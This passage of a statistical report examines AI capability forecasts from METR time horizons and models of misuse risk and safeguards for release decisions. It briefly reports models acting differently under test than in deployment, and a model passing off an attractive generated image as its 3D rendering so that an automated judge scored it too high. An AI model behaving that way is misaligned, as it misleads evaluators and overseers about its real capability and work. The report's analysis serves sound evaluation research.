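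The AI may also behave differently in a test than in deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish the two, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. For a decision about safeguards, a factor above 1 is the worrying case, because it means the AI is more capable in use than the test suggested. In that case, a developer who always lowers test scores to make them realistic would be correcting in the wrong direction.

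### When the factor changes over time

A constant transfer factor shifts the forecast date but leaves the doubling time alone, like a constant error in the human times. If the factor itself changes, the trend is wrong too. Suppose the test horizon doubles every $d$ days and the transfer factor doubles every $g$ days. The horizon in real use then has a doubling time of

$$d_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{1/d + 1/g}$$

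With $d = 131$ and a factor that doubles every year, the doubling time is 96 days. If the factor halves every year, $g$ is negative and the doubling time is 204 days. For the developer who started from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor that starts at 1 and halves every year moves the 167-hour date from 650 days to about 1,015 days, past the limit of 913 days. A constant factor of 0.5 would move it only to 781 days.

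The evidence does not settle which way the factor is moving. In METR's study with maintainers, acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates appeared to rise faster than test scores. Scores on the Remote Labor Index started low, which has left room for very fast gains.

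A factor can quickly go out of date, as an experiment with an automated judge shows. The Center for AI Safety built an AI system to evaluate the freelance projects and tuned it so that its average score for four earlier models matched the human one, about 3%. For two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted only 6.3% and 8.3%. The factor for converting the judge's score to the human one had fallen from about 1 to 0.35 and 0.44. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of properly rendering its crude 3D model, which a judge can miss if it does not open the 3D file.

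### Rankings and trends

The same judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it was a good guide to which model to choose even though it was a poor measure of how many projects a client would accept. If two systems share a transfer factor, it cancels out when they are compared, so tests can support comparisons even when nobody knows how well either system performs in real work.

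There is some evidence that progress carries over to other work. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models did better than older ones by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most groups of occupations. METR presents its maintainer study as a warning against reading benchmark scores literally, not against using benchmarks to compare models.

Tests are also fast, whereas METR's second trial ran for months and still produced an unclear answer, by which time developers had moved on to newer models. An unreleased model has no record of ordinary use. It is therefore sensible to keep the test and give the transfer factor a range. The earlier release example showed that using a range can be enough to reverse a decision.

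### Estimating the factor with an interval

A company can estimate the factor by scoring the same work both ways. It would have the AI attempt a random sample of its real tasks with the tools its staff use, run the automatic tests, and then ask reviewers who do not know who did the work whether they would accept it. Suppose the AI passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers accept 36 of those 60 and none of the other 40. The factor for scoring is 36/60, or 0.6, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 60}$, or about 0.06, and a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.72.

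That interval covers one AI on one company's tasks. To predict the factor somewhere new, an analyst also needs to know how much it varies between places. If ten teams' factors average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15, an eleventh team's factor could plausibly lie between 0.3 and 0.9. More tasks from the same ten teams would not narrow this range. METR's maintainers came from only three projects, too few to estimate the variation well.

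To estimate uplift from a horizon, the company would also have to record how people spend their time. METR's note suggests using screen recordings or logs from coding tools to measure the hours spent prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, for tasks of different lengths and AIs with different horizons. Randomly assigning AI to whole, short projects and paying participants well would reduce the selection that spoiled the second trial. Schwartz and colleagues recommend field tests of ordinary use because benchmarks leave out how people interpret and act on what an AI produces.

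The measurements should cover several generations of models, so that analysts can estimate the factor's trend as well as its level. With only two generations, it is hard to tell a change in the factor from a quirk of one model. Analysts can build this record by reviewing a fresh random sample of work whenever a new model arrives. Such a review would also have exposed the automated judge's error on GPT-5.5 before anyone relied on its score.

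## Extrapolating a capability trend in time

The developer's date for a 167-hour horizon depends on how fast horizons grow. METR estimates the growth rate from a chart of horizons against release dates. Journalists have compared this chart to Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian point out that, unlike the data behind Moore's law, each point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement. The trend line is therefore a model fitted to the output of another model.

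### From horizons to a trend line

METR takes the AIs that had the longest horizon when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

$$\log_2 h_j = a + b\,d_j + e_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the release date of AI $j$ in days, and $e_j$ is its distance above or below the line. The program picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible. The slope $b$ is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is $1/b$, and the line reaches a threshold $H$ on the date

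$$d^{*} = \frac{\log_2 H - a}{b}$$

METR's January 2026 release, for example, includes time horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes for two versions of GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Opus 4.5. On a trend line fitted to these six AIs, the horizon doubles every 137 days, close to METR's 131, and reaches 167 hours at 687 days after the release of Opus 4.5.

The developer's calculation started from the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 rather than from the trend line. That makes little difference here, because the line passes through 309 minutes on the release date. If the newest AI's measured horizon had been twice the trend value, starting from it would make the predicted date one doubling time earlier. The analyst would then have to judge whether the excess was a real advance or a lucky measurement.

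The earliest and latest AIs affect the slope most, because each AI's weight is proportional to the distance between its release date and the average release date. If the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had twice its measured horizon, the six-AI doubling time would rise from 137 to 153 days. Doubling the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, near the middle, would lower it only to 134 days. METR's new task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 because it lowered the GPT-4 horizons at the early end and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 at the late end, and both changes made the line steeper.

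### Horizons treated as exact points

METR fits its trend line to a single estimated time horizon for each AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) notes that this treats the estimates as the true values. The fit therefore ignores their uncertainty, even for Opus 4.5, where the upper end of the interval is more than four times the lower end.

It also leaves out errors that the AIs share. If the long tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy for AIs, every strong AI gets a horizon that is too long, and the points may still lie close to a line, but a steeper one. METR's 2025 fit had an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the line accounted for 98% of the variance in the log horizons. The points were nearly in line, but the slope could still be wrong.

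METR's bootstrap accounts for much of this because it recalculates both the horizons and the trend line for each resampled set of tasks. A regression on the published horizons leaves that information out, so its interval reflects only the scatter of the points around the line.

### The choice of start date and frontier

Switching between METR's trend since 2019 and its trend since 2023 was enough to reverse the developer's decision. Fitting the trend from 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, which puts the 167-hour horizon 440 days after the release of Opus 4.5. The published interval for the 2023 trend, 532 to 800 days, includes neither this figure nor the 976 days predicted by the 2019 trend. The choice of start date therefore adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out, and it shifts the forecast by more than the interval's width.

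An analyst who starts the trend in 2024 also assumes that whatever sped up progress then will continue. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at a factor of 10 a year, compared with about 3.3 under METR's old estimate. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, will by then make up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can't keep growing so quickly.

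One can estimate the break date from the data and include the uncertainty in that estimate. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AIs judge research experiments, does this for a different measure of progress. It tries each release date with at least three AIs on each side, fits separate lines before and after, and places the break where using two lines improves the fit most over using one. It repeats this search in each of 1,000 bootstrap draws. Fixing the break at 11 December 2025 instead narrows the interval for the later doubling time to between 2.3 and 4.8 months. Anyone who picks a break by eye and then reports an interval for the later slope also gets an artificially narrow range, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the break date.

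The estimated doubling time also depends on the definition of the frontier. *BRIDGE* (2026) takes the best AI in each two-month window and finds a doubling time of about six months. It also infers task lengths from AI performance instead of timing people, so its definition of the frontier can't explain the whole difference from METR.

METR keeps only record-setting AIs, which favours those that measured too high by chance. If this bias were constant, it would not change the doubling time. But if companies release more AIs each year, there are more chances for a lucky record, so the bias grows and raises the recent end of the trend line most. Gaps in the data have less predictable effects. METR warns that it may measure some releases late or skip them, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which set a record on the old suite, is missing from the January re-estimates.

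### METR's sensitivity analysis of 2025

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon of 167 working hours. Their doubling time was 212 days, with an interval from 171 to 249. To see how noise in the data affected the date, they made 10,000 random changes for each of several sources and recorded the new date every time:

- They redrew the tasks, the runs and the AIs, each as a separate source.
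- They varied the weights of the task families and the strength of the penalty in the curve fit, in ten combinations.
- They multiplied every human time by a random factor, based on how much the times of different people varied.

Combining the sources of uncertainty gave a central date of late 2029 and an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Most of the spread came from the limited number of tasks and runs. Kwa and colleagues showed the trend for 2024–2025 separately and warned that it rested on only six AIs. The 2024–2025 trend put half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028, before the longer trend's 80% interval began.

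Some people quoted the figure's two-year interval as a forecast. According to the caption, it leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real ones, which were "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". If "majority" means more than half of the variance, and the omitted errors are independent of the others, the full interval should have been at least $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide, or about 2.8 years.

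Kwa and colleagues gave several reasons why the trend might change. Companies were training AIs to carry out long sequences of actions, which could speed up growth or provide a one-time boost. AIs that do AI research could also speed up growth, while limits on computing power could slow it.

For a target this distant, the forecast depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, with a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues estimated that reaching the target would take 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years to that estimate, but doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

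### Four growth shapes that fit equally well

METR's line assumes that horizons grow exponentially. In February 2026, Jonas Moss tested this assumption in the forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Moss replaced METR's two stages with one Bayesian model that jointly estimates the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI and the growth of ability over time. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown, and updates it with the data. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown with 95% probability, given the model and the prior.

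Moss gave ability four possible shapes. A linear rise corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon, and a quadratic one to accelerating growth. A power law can speed up or slow down, although the data favoured speeding up. The saturating shape levels off. A score for predicting left-out observations differed by at most about 6 points among the four, and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was the same to three decimal places. The crossing dates for a 50% horizon were not the same:

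| Growth of ability | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

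The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated coder. The linear and quadratic shapes give dates 10 months apart at the one-month threshold and 31 months apart at the 125-year threshold.

The linear shape has a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days, yet it reaches a one-month horizon a year later than the developer's calculation. Two forecasts of a "one-month horizon" may use different thresholds. If Moss counted a calendar month of 730 hours where METR counts 167 working hours, that alone would account for 2.1 of the 2.8 doublings in a year.

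A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 might rule out some of the shapes, and guessed that the linear one or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss refitted all four to the combined data, and the scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. But the older AIs introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss also tried a shape in which ability becomes infinite on a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

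Ge and colleagues argue that growth in horizons is slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier AIs and found that growth had passed its inflection point, where it starts to slow, in June 2025. Their curve has a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential when errors are measured in minutes. But METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, and squared error measured in minutes depends mostly on the newest AIs, whose horizons are longest. Predicting 180 minutes for a 160-minute horizon counts 16 times as much as predicting 10 minutes for a 5-minute horizon, although the second prediction is off by a factor of two.

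An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice the height it has at its inflection point. The best measured horizon in June 2025 was about an hour and a half, which implies a ceiling near three hours, and Opus 4.5 has already passed that. In a second model, Ge and colleagues multiplied one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, with the reasoning curve's inflection point in June 2026. That model's projections stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then fell below them. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

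### Why a good fit reveals little about distant dates

A short calculation shows how curves can agree on the data and disagree later. Let $x$ be the time in years from the middle of the data, which cover $L$ years on either side. Suppose the logarithm of the horizon really contains a small accelerating term, $c x^2$ doublings. A suitable straight line stays within $cL^2/2$ doublings of this curve throughout the data. Beyond the data, the curve is ahead of the line by

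$$c\left(x^2 - \frac{L^2}{2}\right)$$

With three years of data and $c = 0.27$, the line is never off by more than 0.3 doublings, or 23%, inside the data. Errors that small would be very hard to see, since the interval for Opus 4.5 extends about one doubling in each direction. The error grows to 1.4 doublings one year past the end of the data, 3.0 after two years, and 5.2, a factor of 36, after three.

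When a straight line is the right shape for the trend, an error in its slope causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the distance from the data. The error from choosing the wrong shape grows roughly with the square of that distance in this example, and faster for stronger curvature. Statistics such as $R^2$ measure only how well the model fits the observed data. Testing the model on one left-out observation at a time doesn't help much, because there are usually other observations on both sides of it.

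The law of total variance gives a rough idea of how much the trend's shape matters in Moss's results. This calculation assigns equal probability to the linear, quadratic and power-law shapes and derives a standard deviation (SD) from each interval by treating it as normal. Disagreement between the shapes accounts for 47% of the variance of the date at the one-month threshold and 62% at the 125-year threshold. At 125 years, the total SD is 17 months, but an analyst who fixed the linear shape would report 7 months.

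Equal weights are arbitrary, and the data can't supply better ones, so the analyst has to justify the choice of weights with arguments about computing power, training methods and research. If the analyst adds the saturating shape with a 10% weight, AI has a nearly 10% chance of never reaching the threshold, and the forecast no longer has a mean date. It can still give the probability of reaching the threshold by a certain day, which is what the developer's 913-day rule requires. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst would draw a shape at the start of each run and then draw that shape's parameters.

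Predicting data outside the fitted range is a harder test of a trend than fitting the data. Kwa and colleagues ran this test backwards in time, fitting a trend to AIs from 2023–2025 and leaving out the shortest tasks. Its doubling time was 191 days, close to the 212 days of the full trend since 2019. By January 2026, METR's doubling times for trends starting in 2019 and 2023 were 65 days apart, so the earlier agreement did not guarantee that one line would continue to describe both periods.

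### The dispute over 80% horizons

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AIs. In the model in Moss's post, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. An "80% horizon" can therefore mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly picked tasks of that length.

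Suppose an AI has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, of succeeding on the average task of some length. Half of the tasks of that length are easier, with odds of 20 to 1, and half are harder, with odds of 0.8 to 1. The success rates are 95% and 44%, which average 70%. Because success can't exceed 100%, the easier tasks raise the average less than the harder ones lower it. The AI would succeed on 80% of random tasks only at a shorter length, so the 80% horizon is shorter when defined by random tasks than by the average task. At 50% the gains and losses cancel, and both definitions give the same horizon.

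For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR published 15 minutes. The post claimed a tenfold error based on gaps like these and on the assumption that METR had roughly computed the typical horizon.

A METR researcher objected that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, both hard and easy, so the variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. A typical horizon requires an estimate of the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, which METR never makes. Moss then agreed that it had been wrong to describe METR's method as typical, but doubted that it matched the marginal definition either.

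It was still unclear why Moss's marginal figures were so low. For the newest AI in the comparison, apparently Opus 4.5, the researcher read about 5 minutes from Moss's chart, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR suggested that this was because Moss's model treats the human times as exact, so a bad guess about a task's length looks like unusual difficulty. The statistician's own Bayesian model, which handles timed and estimated tasks separately, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. Moss had already warned that treating the times as known made the intervals too narrow, and expected a smaller gap between the two definitions if the model included errors in the times. The correction and the statistician's result both make it look unlikely that METR's figures are off by a factor of ten.

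The choice between the typical and marginal definitions affects dates less than horizons. With linear growth, switching from typical to marginal delays the one-month date by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030, which corresponds to a factor of about 26 in the horizon, or 4.7 doublings. With the accelerating shapes, the delay is only 11 to 14 months because later doublings take less time. The delays are about the same for the 125-year threshold, at 20 months for the linear shape and 10 to 12 for the others, but the choice of shape affects the date much more than it does at one month.

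### How much independent evidence there is

One might prefer to extrapolate from something that causes progress, such as training compute, instead of from release dates. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checked in August 2026 whether public records would allow this. Of 62 selected AI systems, only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026. All 35 systems with openly available weights had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon.

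Seven systems are too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms and data. A forecaster can still use release dates, as Costa accepts, but must then assume that compute and the other causes of progress will keep growing as before. If spending on compute slowed, the forecaster could learn little from the public data about how much longer each doubling would take.

Costa also compared METR's old and new task suites on the seven systems that have horizons on both. A doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.21 gives 137 days, so the change of suite can explain most of the drop to 131 days. The ends of the interval give 162 and 119 days. The comparison treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to make the estimate of 1.21 too low.

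A forecaster who combines old and new horizons in one chart needs this conversion and should include its uncertainty in the forecast. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between two suites would take about 31 systems measured on both, if those systems were as noisy and as spread out as these seven. METR's November 2026 update requires a new conversion because its tasks are much longer.

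Most of the evidence also comes from METR's current time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. By a standard measure of concentration, the audit's 16 sources were equivalent to fewer than two sources of equal size. Costa selected the systems by hand and does not present them as a census, so these shares could differ in another sample. But Moss, Ge and colleagues, and Nguyen and Fithian all reanalysed METR's data. Moss's linear model and METR's regression both give 4.3 months, so the result holds under a change of statistical method. Other tasks, timed with other people, could still give a different pace.

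## From capability to expected harm and a release decision

A developer can't estimate harm from the predicted date of a 167-hour horizon alone. The developer's invented rule doesn't need such an estimate because its trigger is the horizon itself. To compare expected harm with a limit, the developer needs a decision model that covers how many people would misuse the AI, how often they would succeed and what damage they would do. Researchers published two such models in 2025, one for cyberattacks and one for the safeguards meant to prevent misuse.

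### Four factors multiplied

SaferAI, a French non-profit, led the work on cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The attacks range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying the four factors described earlier: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability $P$ that an attempt succeeds, and damage per success. They first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers gain nothing from AI, then for AIs of increasing capability, and compared the expected damage.

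They split each attack into as many as 14 steps and assume that the attacker has to succeed at all of them, so $P$ is itself a product:

$$P = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here $p(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$ is the probability of success at step $i$, given success at the previous step and an AI with benchmark result $B$. Modest help at every step has a large combined effect. For example, raising the success rate at each of seven steps from 80% to 90% raises the chance that the whole attempt succeeds from 21% to 48%.

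The benchmark result comes from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, or from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks by difficulty and describe an AI by the hardest task it can complete. For the "state of the art", they use scores as of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They also model an AI that can complete every task in both sets.

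A Bayesian network connects all these quantities in a diagram. Each quantity has a probability distribution, and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Here, arrows lead from the benchmark results to the steps, the numbers of attackers and attempts, and the damage. A program then runs the network many times, a method called Monte Carlo propagation.

### From benchmark scores to estimates by experts

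No data show how many more attackers there would be if an AI could solve a harder puzzle. Murray and colleagues therefore ran a Delphi study, in which experts made estimates separately, discussed one another's reasons, and then estimated again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI capability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lay between those two. One model, of ransomware attacks on small companies, needed 50 such sets of estimates from each expert.

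The nine experts covered only that model. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented professional profiles. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their values for quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases ten or more times as high as the simulated ones. Eight of the nine models therefore rely on a method that gave much lower totals than human experts did on the only model where the two could be compared.

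In two of the nine models, AI at the October 2025 level appears to reduce the expected damage. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Another is how the program converts estimates into averages. For each quantity, it fits a curve with the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. Suppose that without AI the most likely value is 10, in a range from 2 to 100. The mean is then 23.7. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range from 8 to 20, the mean falls to 12.7. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, so some of the apparent reduction comes from a change in the width of the ranges.

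### How uncertain the total is

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could supposedly do, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart two experts' estimates can be. In almost all of the nine models, the distribution of total risk became wider as the AI became more capable, so the estimates are least certain for the AIs that would worry a developer most.

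Murray and colleagues chart these widths without giving figures, but a minimum can be estimated from one result. For the human experts, the mean increase in total risk lay above the range that contains the middle half of the results. If the distribution is lognormal, one standard deviation must then be a factor of at least 3.9 in either direction, and the upper end of a 95% interval would be at least about 200 times the lower end. Such a mean can depend on very few experts. If eight experts expect a loss of $10 million and a ninth expects $500 million, the average is $64 million, and 86% of it comes from the ninth expert.

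The error bars in the main results are much narrower than a 95% interval because they cover only the middle half of the results. The calculation also divides the risk with AI by the mean of the baseline risk, which treats the baseline as exactly known. But the baseline data are poor, since attackers rarely publish their failures. If both risks were equally uncertain and their errors independent, including the baseline's uncertainty would make the SD of the ratio $\sqrt{2}$ times as large on a log scale. Errors that change both risks by the same factor, such as a wrong count of attackers, would cancel.

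Murray and colleagues also measured how much learning one of the four factors changes the distribution of total risk, on average, and found similar effects for all four. If four independent factors contribute equally to the variance on a log scale, learning one exactly reduces the SD by only 13%, so even a perfect study of success rates would leave most of the uncertainty.

The experts' ranges are a further source of doubt. An expert who disagrees with everyone else has reason to give a wide range. For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the estimate from the group's mean. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts' ranges were hardly wider when their estimates were far from the mean. One expert estimated a third of the baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

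Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models can already help to set priorities and show where experts disagree. This is reasonable, because setting priorities involves comparing estimates with each other, and errors that the estimates share partly cancel. A release decision usually requires comparing the total expected harm with a limit, which doesn't cancel those errors.

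The ranges also don't include the uncertainty in several fixed assumptions. One is that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, as if it had no safeguards. Another is that potential victims adopt no new defences. Both assumptions make the risk look higher. The models also use the two technical benchmarks to estimate how much AI helps with deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests, so that estimate could be too high or too low.

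### The arithmetic of safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models the safeguards that the cyber model leaves out. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In the example, a hypothetical developer has an AI that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards such as refusals, filters and account bans keep the added risk below a threshold.

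The calculation needs these inputs:

- Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts per year, $a$, and the damage per success, $D$.
- They also estimate how long people persist with an attempt, as a probability density $f_T(t)$, and the chance of success after time $t$ without AI, $p_{\text{none}}(t)$.
- Tests of the AI without safeguards help the experts to estimate the chance of success with its help, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, and the number of harmful requests a person would make per day, $Q$.
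- A red team, which is a group of people paid to get past the safeguards, provides the time needed to get $r$ requests answered, $E(r)$.

The added risk, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the expected damage with the protected AI minus the expected damage without any AI:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt, \qquad R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

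The success curve for the protected AI comes from

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

This means a person makes the same progress as without safeguards, but later, because getting past them takes time. If a day's progress without safeguards involves $Q$ requests, and safeguards add $e$ days to each request, the same progress takes $1 + eQ$ days.

Suppose people make 20 attempts a year and persist for 2.5 months on average, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Each month of work raises an attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points without AI and by 0.8 points with the unprotected AI. The expected damage is then $50 million a year without AI and $400 million with the unprotected AI. If people want to make three requests per day of work and the safeguards delay each request by a day, the work takes four times as long. Expected damage falls to $100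 million a year, so the added risk compared with no AI is $50 million. A developer that limits added risk to $80 million a year can release the AI with these safeguards.

The published formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains a misprint. It uses $p_{\text{pre}}$, the curve for the unprotected AI, where the definitions require $p_{\text{none}}$. As printed, it gives an added risk of 100 − 400, or −$300 million. Since safeguards can only slow people down, the added risk calculated this way is never above zero, so every AI would pass.

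### Six simplifying assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this calculation. They say that some are false but that all can be made conservative:

1. A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. The attempts are independent.
4. AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt needs.
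5. People make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
6. People want a fixed number of requests answered per day and gain little from more.

In the cyber model, AI can also increase the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage, but the second and fourth assumptions rule out these effects. Suppose that releasing the AI in the safeguards example raises attempts from 20 to 30 a year. The damage with the protected AI becomes $150 million, the added risk doubles to $100 million, and the AI no longer passes, even though the red team's results are the same.

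The third assumption matters less for expected damage, because the total is the sum of the expected damage from each attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if one person's success makes others more likely to succeed, very bad years become more common. A developer who worries about the worst years would need to model this effect.

### Three months to respond

Safeguards can also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes the AI answer any request. Because attempts take a long time, the risk rises gradually. With their example values, it passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to correct the problem within one month, which Clymer and colleagues conclude is fast enough.

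The month starts when the developer notices that the risk is rising. If a jailbreak goes unnoticed for two months, no margin remains. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although a well-publicised one might attract more people.

The three-month figure has no range, even though it comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws random starting dates for the attempts, but the success curves, the number of attempts and the damage stay fixed. The simulation therefore includes random variation but not uncertainty about the fixed inputs. In the cyber model, by contrast, each run draws new values from the experts' distributions.

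To illustrate what a range would add, suppose the time to the threshold has a median of three months and is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way (one SD). If that time is lognormally distributed, the risk has a 6% chance of passing the threshold within one month. If the developer takes an extra month to notice the jailbreak, the risk has two months to rise, and the chance becomes 28%.

### Cautious values or a full distribution

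Clymer and colleagues mainly handle what they don't know by choosing cautious values. For example, their red team is more skilled than the novices it represents and may start with whichever requests are easiest to get answered. One advantage of this approach is that experts who cannot agree on a distribution may still agree that a value is pessimistic. Another is that an outside reviewer can check each choice separately. Caution also makes sense when the harm would be irreversible and a delay would do little damage.

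But the cautious value isn't always obvious. Because the added risk is the risk with AI minus the risk without it, assuming a higher risk without AI makes the AI look safer. In the example, doubling the chance of success without AI raises the existing risk to $100 million and reduces the added risk to zero.

A less obvious case is the number of requests per day, for which Clymer and colleagues treat an upper bound as conservative. An upper bound is conservative when the red team tests how quickly the developer fixes weaknesses, because the red team gets more answers before each fix. In the equation for the protected AI, however, more requests per day mean more time lost to the safeguards, and so less added risk, as long as $p_{\text{pre}}$ stays the same. If people in the example needed one request a day instead of three, the safeguards would slow them by a factor of two instead of four,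 and the added risk would be $150 million instead of $50 million.

A safety case also depends on many claims all being true. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. The safeguards case has eleven claims at the lowest level. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, there would be only a 57% chance that all eleven were true. To be 95% sure that all eleven are true, the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. One false claim would leave a gap in the argument, but it would not make the AI dangerous.

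Too much caution has drawbacks too. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. After several false alarms, people may also ignore a real one. When an analysis combines several pessimistic values, as in the Superfund assessments, nobody chooses the overall level of caution.

The alternative is to estimate a full distribution for the added risk and compare it with a limit. Suppose the added risk has a median of $20 million a year and is the product of four independent lognormal factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way (one SD). The table shows the results of applying three possible rules to this distribution.

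| Rule | Result | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage below $80 million | $52 million | Yes |
| At most a 10% chance of exceeding $80 million | 16% | No |
| Below $80 million with every factor at its 95th percentile | $1.9 billion | No |

The first two rules give different answers because one limits the average loss and the other the chance of a large loss. A developer should therefore decide before the evaluation which of these to limit. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to limit the chance of a large loss. They also think that experts find it hard to allow for rare, extreme losses when they estimate an average.

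A distribution can make an estimate look more precise than it is. If each factor is uncertain by a factor of 3 instead of 2, the median is still $20 million, but the expected damage rises from $52 million to $224 million, and the first rule would no longer allow release. The decision changes when the uncertainty per factor reaches about 2.3. Nine experts probably couldn't tell an uncertainty of 2 from one of 3 for something like the number of future attackers, so reporting "$52 million" would greatly overstate what anyone knows.

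The two approaches work best in sequence. If the AI passes even with pessimistic values throughout, and the analyst has checked that each one increases the added risk, the developer doesn't need a distribution. If it fails, the analyst can't tell whether the danger is real or results from combining so many pessimistic values. The developer then needs the distribution, and also needs to check how wide it would have to be to change the decision.

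### Limits on risk instead of capability

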